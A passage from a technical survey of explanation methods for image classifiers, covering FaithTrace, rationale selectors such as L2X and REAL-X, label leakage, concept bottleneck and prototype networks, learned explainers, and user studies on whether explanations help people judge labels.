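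FaithTrace's score, like the gradient, also measures how sensitive the logit is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed to it. If the toy classifier had a third feature, reeds, with a weight of 3, and the photograph had no reeds, the direction for "reeds" would be $(0, 0, 1)$ and its score would be 3, the highest of the three. FaithTrace would then explain the label by reeds, which contributed nothing to the logit. Adding reeds would have raised the logit, but a reader wants to know what did raise it. Integrated Gradients, as TEXTER uses it, would give reeds a score of zero. Most of FaithTrace's candidates describe the class in general, so some are bound to describe features missing from the photograph.

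### A contest that FaithTrace could not lose

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, the top phrase from each method had these directional scores:

| Method | Mean directional score | Share of scores below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the same list | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

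Yamauchi and colleagues' conclusion that FaithTrace is more faithful rests on the directional score, which is the quantity FaithTrace maximises. All four methods choose from the same 130 phrases, and FaithTrace takes the one with the highest score, so no other method can beat it on any photograph. If someone shuffled the phrases among the directions, so that "reeds" stood for the direction of "pointed beak", FaithTrace would still win with the same scores, even though the explanations would be nonsense.

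The table is more informative about the other rows. Text-To-Concept's best match with the image has a negative score in 39% of cases, which supports the complaint that what is visible in an image is not necessarily what influences the logit. TEXTER does better even though it does not maximise the directional score, which is some evidence for isolating the important features first. It might have done better without the sparse autoencoder, which Yamauchi and colleagues used and which had made its concept images less reliable on ResNet-50. FaithTrace's 3.6% means that none of the 130 phrases had a positive score for 36 of the 1,000 photographs.

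A second measure takes larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature list, and records the change in a confidence score between 0 and 1. FaithTrace does not maximise this change directly, but both measures use the same directions, so a high score on one makes a high score on the other likely. For FaithTrace's top three phrases on ResNet-50, steps towards the phrase raised confidence by a total of 0.032 over six step sizes, or about half a percentage point per step, compared with a total of 0.010 for TEXTER. Steps away from the phrase lowered confidence by a total of 0.048. The effects were about four times as large for misclassified photographs, so they may be small here partly because the network was already confident.

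Neither measure tests whether a direction matches the meaning of its phrase. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues moved features a long way in a phrase's direction and synthesised pictures for the moved features. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" had more blue and more feather-like texture, and the one for "perched on rock" had rocky surfaces. These few examples are encouraging, but the aligner learns from photographs in which some things nearly always occur together. If herons usually stand in wetlands, the direction for "wetland habitat" may include long necks and grey feathers, which would raise the logit for heron.

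In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a jay "little blue heron". The other methods explained the label with "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background misled the classifier.

They may well be right, and an explanation like this is much more useful for finding a fault than one about the bird's beak. But the phrases came from models that were prompted to describe a little blue heron, and "wetland habitat" would score highly for that label even if the jay were sitting in a garden. Replacing the photograph's background and running the classifier again would test the conclusion directly, but they did not report doing this. For a broader test, one could add a cue to the training photographs, as the TCAV experiment did with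 printed captions, and count how often the top phrase refers to it.

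## Networks whose prediction must rest on the evidence they show

A classifier can ignore an explanation that another network adds after the label. The explanation-first model for sentence pairs avoided this by computing the label from the explanation alone, but free text can easily contain hidden cues. Other researchers therefore restrict the evidence to words from the input, a fixed list of attributes, or comparisons with stored image patches, and then compute the label from that evidence. This makes the final step easy to inspect, but it does not show how the network arrived at the evidence, where most of the problems arise.

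### Predicting a rating from a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two recurrent networks to predict the ratings in beer reviews. The first, the generator, reads the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. The program then draws a selection of words, called a rationale, from these probabilities. The second network, the encoder, predicts the rating from the rationale alone. For one beer with five stars for its look, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

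Nobody tells the generator which words are right. With $z_t = 1$ for a selected word and 0 for any other, the two networks together minimise the average of

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating. The second is a penalty for every selected word, and the third is a penalty for each time a selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, one of the values they tried, the penalty for the six-word phrase about the colour is $6 \times 0.0003 + 2 \times 0.0006 = 0.003$. Six isolated words would start and stop 12 times, for a penalty of 0.009. These penalties are large enough to matter, since a network that read complete reviews had an average squared error of 0.0087. Because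 the selection is random, training uses a REINFORCE-style estimate, as it did for the bird generator.

The reviews came from a website where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so a network could predict the appearance rating from praise of the smell. To discourage this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings differed more. They left out taste because it still correlated too strongly with the overall rating. For 994 other reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence describes. The table gives the share of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect:

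| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier using words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, each word selected independently | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All four methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. Predictions from the rationales were nearly as accurate as those from the full text. In a second task, finding similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, rationales with 11.6% of the words scored 54.6 on a measure of search quality, compared with 53.0 for the full question text and 60.0 for the titles. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) made the selection differentiable and reported lower rating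 errors than the original method.

### A selector for a finished classifier

Lei and colleagues' network explains only its own ratings. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a selector for a classifier that already exists and stays fixed. Their method, L2X, looks for the $k$ input features that reveal the most about the classifier's output, as measured by mutual information:

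$$\max \; I(X_S; Y)$$

Here $X_S$ is the selected part of the input and $Y$ is the classifier's label. The exact value is out of reach because it requires the probability of each label given any possible selection. L2X therefore trains another network, $q$, to predict the label from the selected features, and relies on the inequality

$$I(X_S; Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \text{constant}$$

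Errors in $q$ can only lower the right side, so increasing that side raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The selector and $q$ are trained together to increase it.

L2X also replaces each random choice of a feature with a differentiable approximation. It adds random noise to the features' scores, divides the results by a temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax. If two features have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.8, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The temperature of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used gives 0.88 and 0.12, which is closer to choosing a single feature. After training, the selector needs one forward pass per input, while LIME and Kernel SHAP run the classifier many times.

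To test the selections, Chen and colleagues gave the original classifier only the selected features, with zeros everywhere else, and checked whether it produced the same label as before. They also asked people to judge from the selected text whether a film review was positive:

| Classifier | Evidence selected | Classifier gives the same label | People give the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
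| CNN for film reviews | 10 words | Over 90% | 84.4% |
| Two-level LSTM for film reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
| CNN that tells the digits 3 and 8 apart | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | Not tested |

The 84.4% is slightly higher than the 83.3% that Chen and colleagues cite for people who read the whole review. Testing with the original classifier was a good choice because, unlike the network $q$, it never trained with the selector. Joint training allows the selector and $q$ to develop a code.

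### When the position gives away the answer

Label leakage occurs when an explanation encodes the answer instead of showing the evidence for it. For example, a selector could receive a whole photograph but be allowed to show a predictor only one pixel, in a collection where the two top corners are always black. If the selector shows the left corner for a western grebe and the right corner for a Laysan albatross, a predictor trained alongside it learns which corner goes with which bird. The predictor is then always right, even though the pixel it sees is black in both cases.

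Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that L2X can encode the label in its choice of pixels. They trained it on handwritten digits with a limit of one pixel per image, and it still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. They also proved that this kind of encoding can be the best solution, so the penalty meant to keep explanations short can encourage it. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes every selected feature, then a selector and predictor trained together do best by selecting at most one feature.

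Selected words can also act as a code. Lei and colleagues' generator could select a comma to signal a good smell and a full stop to signal a bad one. A comma is as short as a rationale can be, and it would count as correct in their evaluation if it came from a sentence about smell. Their published examples contain sensible phrases, so this extreme case did not happen, but high precision does not rule out a milder form of coding.

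*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) names two conditions for a good rationale. Sufficiency means that the rationale alone leads to the same prediction. Comprehensiveness means that the remaining text does not contain enough information to predict the label. The comma is sufficient for an encoder that has learned the code, but it isn't comprehensive, because the rating can still be predicted from the rest of the review. A rationale that gives real evidence can also fail comprehensiveness if the reviewer praises the smell twice and the rationale includes only one of the mentions.

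Retraining on the selected features, as the ROAR test does with damaged images, doesn't expose the code either. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new network can learn the same code. Their solution is to train the predictor on selections that have nothing to do with the input. For every training image, a coin toss decides whether each feature is visible. With $r$ for this random selection and $m(x,r)$ for the partly hidden image, the predictor maximises

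$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big]$$

In the example with the two corners, the left corner is now visible equally often for grebes and albatrosses. If the two species are equally common, the predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 when given only that corner, and the selector's score is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. A patch of plumage that raises the probability of the correct species to 0.9 would score $\log 0.9 = -0.11$. Jethani and colleagues use such a predictor to evaluate selectors, a method they call EVAL-X, and to train their own selector, REAL-X. They report that EVAL-X detects encoded predictions and that REAL-X did better than the earlier methods, including in an evaluation by radiologists.

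REAL-X removes the incentive to encode the label in the choice of features, but it still rewards features that predict the classifier's label, whether or not the classifier used them. For example, the imaginary classifier labels any bird on water "western grebe". If most birds on water in the collection have a long pointed beak and few other birds do, the beak predicts that label well, so the selector could show the beak and leave out the water.

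Training the selector and predictor together can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can show the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the selector never has to show the troponin result. LRP had a similar problem with the moneybag that acted only through an LSTM's gate.

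### Predicting attributes before the species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did not select parts of the input. Their network first predicts 112 of CUB's attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those predictions alone. The CNN Inception-v3, written $g$, computes one number per attribute. A single linear layer $f$ turns these numbers into a score for each species. With $c_j$ for the correct value of attribute $j$, training minimises

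$$\sum_x \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the species and $L_C$ the error on an attribute. This is joint training. In sequential training, $g$ first learns the attributes and then $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions. In independent training, $f$ learns from the correct attributes and receives predicted ones only in use. The table compares all three with an ordinary version of the CNN:

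| Network | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential training | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary CNN | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary CNN does not predict attributes, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict them from its internal responses. The best bottleneck model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary CNN at identifying species. On knee X-rays, where ten clinical findings served as the concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly smaller average error in grading arthritis than the model without a bottleneck (0.418 compared with 0.441).

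An ordinary CNN that also learned to predict the attributes as a second output had the lowest error on CUB, at 16.2%. But editing the predicted attributes can change the label only in a bottleneck, not in this CNN. Suppose a bottleneck's score for western grebe is three times the value for "red eye" plus the value for "white throat", and the network estimates these values at 0.1 and 0.9. The grebe's score is 1.2, so if Laysan albatross scores 2.0, the network predicts albatross. If a bird watcher sees that the eye is red and changes 0.1 to 1, the grebe's score rises to 3.9 and the label changes to western grebe.

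Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing wrong attribute predictions with the correct values, and report that accuracy rose substantially beyond that of an ordinary network. The same kind of edit can show whether the network would still have chosen "western grebe" if it had judged the eye to be black. As Koh and colleagues emphasise, the edit changes the network's estimate and not the bird, so it does not show why the network judged the eye to be red, which it may have inferred from the lake.

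Because individual attribute labels in CUB are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A network trained on these labels has to report a red eye for every bird of a red-eyed species, even when a branch hides the eye. The easiest way to do that may be to recognise the species first and then list its usual attributes. Those attributes would still determine the predicted species, but they would not be evidence from the photograph. The corrections in the simulation are also less impressive if their values come from the species' list, because the full list of 112 attributes is nearly enough to identify the species. The X-ray data do not have this problem, since doctors assessed the findings for each image.

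### Extra information in the attribute values

A bottleneck can also leak information about the class through the exact values of its attributes. If a jointly trained network gives "red eye" a value of 0.90 for western grebes and 0.99 for bronzed cowbirds, both values correctly indicate a red eye. But the linear layer can use the difference to tell the species apart, and a reader who sees only "red eye: yes" would not know that it had.

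Joint training allows this because the species error also adjusts the attribute predictions. Koh and colleagues attribute joint training's better accuracy on CUB to its ability to modify the concepts to improve the prediction. Some of its four-point lead over the other bottlenecks may therefore come from information unrelated to the attributes' names. The low attribute error rate cannot rule this out, because it treats predictions of 0.90 and 0.99 as equally correct.

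*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds penalties during training that limit how much information can pass through the concepts. The researchers corrected one group of attributes at a time on CUB, and accuracy rose with every group. They conclude that the penalised models have minimal leakage. The rise shows that the predicted label depends on the attribute values, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because a network could respond to every correction and still use small differences between uncorrected values.

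*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also sets the attributes to wrong values. If a network's label depends on its concepts, correct values should improve its predictions and wrong values should worsen them. On CUB, a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, improved less with correct values than an ordinary bottleneck did. A third design, LDCBM, which ties each concept to a group of the CNN's filters, improved about as much as the ordinary bottleneck, and wrong values worsened its predictions more than the embedding model's. The pattern was similar for photographs of animals and of faces. Giving each concept more numbers therefore seems to make it easier for the network to bypass the concepts' stated values.

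### Comparing a bird with stored patches

Concept bottlenecks need people to label the attributes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which needs only the species labels. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, so it explains a label in the form "this looks like that".

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the CNN produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with a list of $D$ numbers at each, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes. A prototype is another list of $D$ numbers that belongs to one species. The network then computes the label in four steps:

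1. It calculates the squared distance between each prototype and the list at each of the 49 positions.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity score, with smaller distances giving higher scores.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest score.
4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

For a photograph of a grebe, two grebe prototypes might score 4 and 3, and two albatross prototypes 4.5 and 1. If each prototype counts only for its own species and all the weights are 1, the totals are 7 for grebe and 5.5 for albatross, so the network predicts grebe. The user can see each prototype's source patch next to the part of the new photograph that resembles it most, and can check the addition.

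Training has to produce prototypes that are typical of their own species and absent from others. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes the loss as a weighted sum of three parts. With $z$ for the list at one position, $p$ for a prototype and $P_y$ for the prototypes of the correct species $y$, one can write the loss for a photograph as

$$-\log p_y \;+\; \lambda_1 \min_{p \in P_y} \min_z \lVert z - p \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_2 \min_{p \notin P_y} \min_z \lVert z - p \rVert^2$$

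The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is small when some part of the photograph lies close to a prototype of the right species. The third is small when the parts of the photograph lie far from the prototypes of all other species.

A newly learned prototype is a list of numbers that does not correspond to any picture. ProtoPNet therefore finds the training-image patch whose list is closest and replaces the prototype with that list. According to the review *This looks like what?* (2025), training alternates among three steps. The first adjusts the CNN and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed, the second replaces the prototypes with real patches, and the third adjusts only the last layer. After the replacement, the patch shown to the user is the one the network compares images with.

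Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same kind of CNN without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined matched the accuracy of some of the best networks of the time, but a user would then have to read several sets of comparisons.

### What the network finds similar

ProtoPNet shows which patches it compared and how similar they are by its measure, but not which features make them similar, and these may not be the ones a person would expect. Suppose each patch has two features, the redness of the eye and the amount of water around it, and a prototype has the values $(1, 3)$. A red eye against grass has the values $(1, 0)$, so its squared distance from the prototype is 9. A black eye against water has the values $(0, 3)$, so its squared distance is 1. The network would match the black eye with the prototype, while a person who saw the red eye in the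 prototype would choose the bird with the red eye.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by explaining the prototypes themselves. It changes one property of an image at a time, such as hue, texture or shape, and measures how far the similarity score falls. A user can then learn that a prototype showing a red patch responds mainly to its texture. Hoffmann and colleagues found more direct evidence of a mismatch in 2021. Crafted noise could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons, and so could JPEG compression artefacts, which people barely notice.

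The location can also mislead. Each of the 49 positions corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, but after many convolutional layers, its values depend on a much larger part of the photograph. For example, a highlighted head may match a prototype partly because of the lake around it.

### A CNN whose last layer is already a heatmap

Another way to build the evidence into the prediction is to simplify the end of the network until its feature maps can serve as the explanation. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, assign each final feature map to one class, with about six maps per class for the larger image collections. The score of class $c$ is the average of all the values in its $R$ maps, each with $Z$ positions:

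$$Y_c = \frac{1}{RZ} \sum_{k \in c} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Averaging a class's maps gives a heatmap whose average is exactly the class's score. One forward pass produces these heatmaps for all classes. Farvardin and Chapman prove that they match Grad-CAM, though the match holds only up to a constant factor. Class activation mapping already offered something close to this, but here each feature map contributes to only one class, so its meaning does not depend on a separate table of weights.

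They also limit how much each layer can change the maps. Layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\big) X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L} \tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

where $F$ stands for the layer's convolutions. At layer 20, the new contribution has a weight of only 5%, so a user can follow a class's map as it develops. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps responded to the grass in the background. The network suppressed the grass after layer 9, and from layer 12 onwards the maps largely agreed with Grad-CAM.

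On 100 classes from ImageNet, this network was 81.8% accurate. ResNet-18 reached 77.7% with the same simple training procedure and 83.4% with its usual one. On two collections of small images, the network was also 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best ResNet. These losses are small, and Farvardin and Chapman did not report results for their network with the better training procedure.

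They tested the heatmaps by removing pixels and measuring accuracy. They say they removed the most important pixels first, but their discussion makes sense only if they removed the least important first, since a good map then keeps accuracy high. RISE and occlusion did best over the first 20% of pixels removed. Between 40% and 60%, the built-in maps did about as well, and beyond 60% they did better than occlusion.

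The maps contain no negative values, so they cannot show evidence against a class. The network divides each class's score by the sum of all the scores, so its output for one class also depends on the others. As with softmax, a higher score for Laysan albatross lowers the western grebe's share without changing the grebe's map. As with ProtoPNet, a position in the last layer draws on a large area of the photograph, so the exact sum applies to the feature maps and not to the pixels.

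B-cos networks, which Farvardin and Chapman cite as an alternative, extend the idea to the whole network. They change the basic operation of each layer so that the entire calculation for any one photograph reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs. The terms of this sum can serve as an attribution, although the weights differ from photograph to photograph.

### Training a network to rank pixels

All these designs except L2X and REAL-X require building a new classifier. For a classifier already in use, researchers can train a separate network to produce the heatmaps, as Møller and colleagues did with Ra-NEM. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also uses deletion and insertion scores as the training target for its explainer, a network that learns to rank the regions of a photograph.

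Sorting regions has no useful derivative, so a soft ranking replaces it. The soft ranking is a table of numbers between 0 and 1. Each entry gives the degree to which a region belongs at a given rank, and every row and column adds up to 1. If two regions have nearly equal scores, each belongs about half to first place and half to second, and the program half covers both. As their scores move apart, the table approaches a definite order.

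The classifier stays fixed, so it cannot learn a code from the explainer as L2X's predictor did. But the explainer can still learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, as Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks did. Schinagl and colleagues therefore rank whole grid squares instead of pixels, randomly vary the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks in the map.

Most of their experiments use vision transformers. The one test on a CNN used ConvNeXt Small and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The results are averages over black, grey and blurred replacements:

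| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.004 |
| Explainer | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.005 |
| Explainer with three extra training steps on each photograph | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.313 |

The explainer is much better than Grad-CAM on deletion but worse on insertion, even though it was trained on both. Schinagl and colleagues compared it only with Grad-CAM and similar methods on this network, so the test does not show whether it would beat RISE or Integrated Gradients on a CNN. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it also came first on ROAD, which it was not trained on, with 0.555 against 0.543 for the next best method.

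An explainer can score well on a classifier it was not trained for. When Schinagl and colleagues used an explainer trained for one transformer to explain another, the difference between its insertion and deletion scores fell by only 9%, from 0.715 to 0.650. They suggest that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence. This is plausible for photographs that both classifiers label correctly, and the test used only those, but such an explainer could miss a fault that only one of the classifiers has.

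Another experiment, also on a transformer, produced this failure. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier further, until it correctly labelled every sunglasses photograph that had a circle. The explainer had been trained on the original classifier, and its first map highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The map shifted to the circle only after the explainer trained for a few more steps on the photograph being explained, using the altered classifier.

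## Whether explanations help the people who read them

Suppose a bird watcher gets the label "western grebe" with a heatmap over the photograph. They may like having the heatmap. It may also help them predict how the classifier will label the next photograph, notice when a label is wrong, or identify more birds correctly. Studies often mix these four outcomes, but an explanation can help with one and not another. For example, a heatmap that highlights the lake instead of the bird would help someone predict the classifier's mistakes, but it would not teach them what a grebe looks like.

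Whether people like an explanation is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the explanation helps them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought it helped them, and they were more confident in their choices, but their decisions were statistically worse.

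### DARPA's four conditions

DARPA planned to measure these outcomes separately. Gunning and Aha list users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system's behaviour in new situations, their success at the task, and whether they know when to trust the system. Each research team was to test its system under four conditions:

- The system gives its decisions without explanations.
- It explains every decision.
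- It gives partial explanations, to show which parts of an explanation matter.
- Users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain its decisions.

A study of whether explanations help people also needs to test a conventional system, because making a network explainable can change its accuracy. Suppose people identify 66% of birds correctly using an explainable system with its explanations switched off, 70% with the explanations on, and 72% using a conventional system. The explanations add four points, but people would still do better with the conventional system.

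*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide deck by Matt Turek of DARPA, summarises the results from about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 worked without supervision, for example online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes or failure rates, so these findings are hard to weigh against individual studies.

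One result in the slides shows why the outcomes need separate tests. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar X-rays, chosen to teach them how the program decides. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting the condition. They had learned something about the program, but the result does not show that they diagnosed patients better with its help.

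### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured whether explanations help people spot wrong labels. They recruited 320 people online, about half for ImageNet photographs and half for photographs of dog breeds. Each person saw a photograph with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a CNN, and decided whether the label was correct.

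One group got no further help. Two others also saw heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class's score high. A fourth group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted class whose responses in the CNN's last convolutional layer were closest to those of the new photograph. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

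The photographs came in three equal groups: correctly classified, misclassified, and adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the CNN fail. The table gives the average accuracy of people's decisions:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
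| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the nearest examples helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dogs, people did significantly worse with the nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. The nearest examples probably had different effects because the wrong class resembles the right one more closely in dogs. When the CNN labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the nearest lorikeets had a visibly different pattern of blue and orange. But a wrong dog label usually names a similar breed, so the examples look like the dog in the photograph and seem to confirm the mistake.

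About two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. No group scored that high on dogs. People tended to accept labels, and Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made them accept more of them.

To reflect ordinary use, where most labels are correct, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs. They compared people's accuracy with that of a program that accepts every label above a fixed confidence level. On ImageNet, the program was right 80.79% of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.79%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77%. On dogs, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the program's 81.14%, while those with the nearest examples reached 82.88%. The nearest examples had lowered accuracy on dogs in the earlier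 results but raised it here. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept labels will tend to raise accuracy when most labels are right and lower it when most are wrong.

People who saw the conspicuous-object maps on ordinary ImageNet photographs also did clearly better than the program, even though these maps contain no information about the classifier. A heatmap can therefore improve decisions without reflecting what the network used, perhaps by directing attention to the object. The improvement is not evidence that people understood the classifier.

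Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people made better decisions when heatmaps fit human-drawn boxes more closely. The correlation was never higher than 0.22. They also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time. This agrees with the main ImageNet result, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

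### Four explanations for one bird

A person who sees only one label with one explanation may accept the label by default. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, added a harder test in which participants compare four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Most used CUB, and participants never saw the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

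The studies covered Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other networks that build explanations into their predictions. ProtoTree uses stored patches, as ProtoPNet does, but arranges them as a series of yes-or-no decisions. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows it as a heatmap. In the table, the first two columns come from the test with one prediction and the last two from the test with four, where guessing gives 25%:

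| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the right species when the network was right | Chose the right species when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. The study shows that the explanations gave people too little reason to reject wrong predictions, but it cannot show how much they increased belief, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden.

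Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four species the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but chose the right species only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The map for the predicted species evidently looked different from the others, which helped people recognise the network's choice but not judge whether it was correct. This probably also explains much of the 71.2% accuracy when the network was right, because recognising its choice was then enough to get the right species.

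People's judgments of which patches look alike often differed from those of the prototype networks. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06. Kim and colleagues had simplified both the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations for their participants. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one prediction has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matching patches. A ProtoTree explanation can involve up to ten decisions, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants made only the last two. Someone using the full explanations would have more information but also much more to read.

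Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a system without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people would give up a good deal of accuracy for explanations that had not reliably helped them find the right answer.

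Written reasons with highlighted regions had worked much better in *Multimodal Explanations*, where they helped people judge whether an answer about an activity photograph was right. Those participants could see the label and knew what activities such as vacuuming look like, so they could notice when a reason did not fit the picture. Most people cannot do this for a species they have never seen, especially when its name is hidden.

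### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

Heatmaps exposed the text tag that identified the horse photographs, but a tag in the corner is easy to recognise as a shortcut. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also reveal shortcuts that the user does not know to look for. They trained networks to rely on artificial cues, so they knew which shortcuts the explanations should reveal, and then tried attribution maps, concept-based methods and methods that find the most influential training examples.

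These methods were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was not a visible object. For instance, if a classifier relies on background blur, a heatmap may highlight the background, but a person will probably suspect a lake or grass there instead of the blur. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not, so a user could waste time on a fault that does not exist.

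A tool that lets people test their suspicions may work better. Turek describes a Carnegie Mellon University tool for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has secretly altered to mislabel images that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The tool generates altered images that hint at possible triggers. The user can add a suspected trigger to other images and check whether the label changes. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detection systems alone. The advantage may come less from the images than from being able to run the classifier again, which a finished heatmap does not allow.

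### Teaching people to tell birds apart

People can also use explanations to learn a task they will later do without the network. To learn to tell two bird species apart, for example, they need an explanation of what separates them. The phrase critic helped explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, but it did so without changing the bird in the image and rerunning the classifier. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of change to the bird's features inside the network.

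Their CNN turns each CUB photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 512 numbers at each. To find out what would make the auklet look like a cormorant to the classifier, the program copies the numbers from some positions in a cormorant's grid into the auklet's:

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

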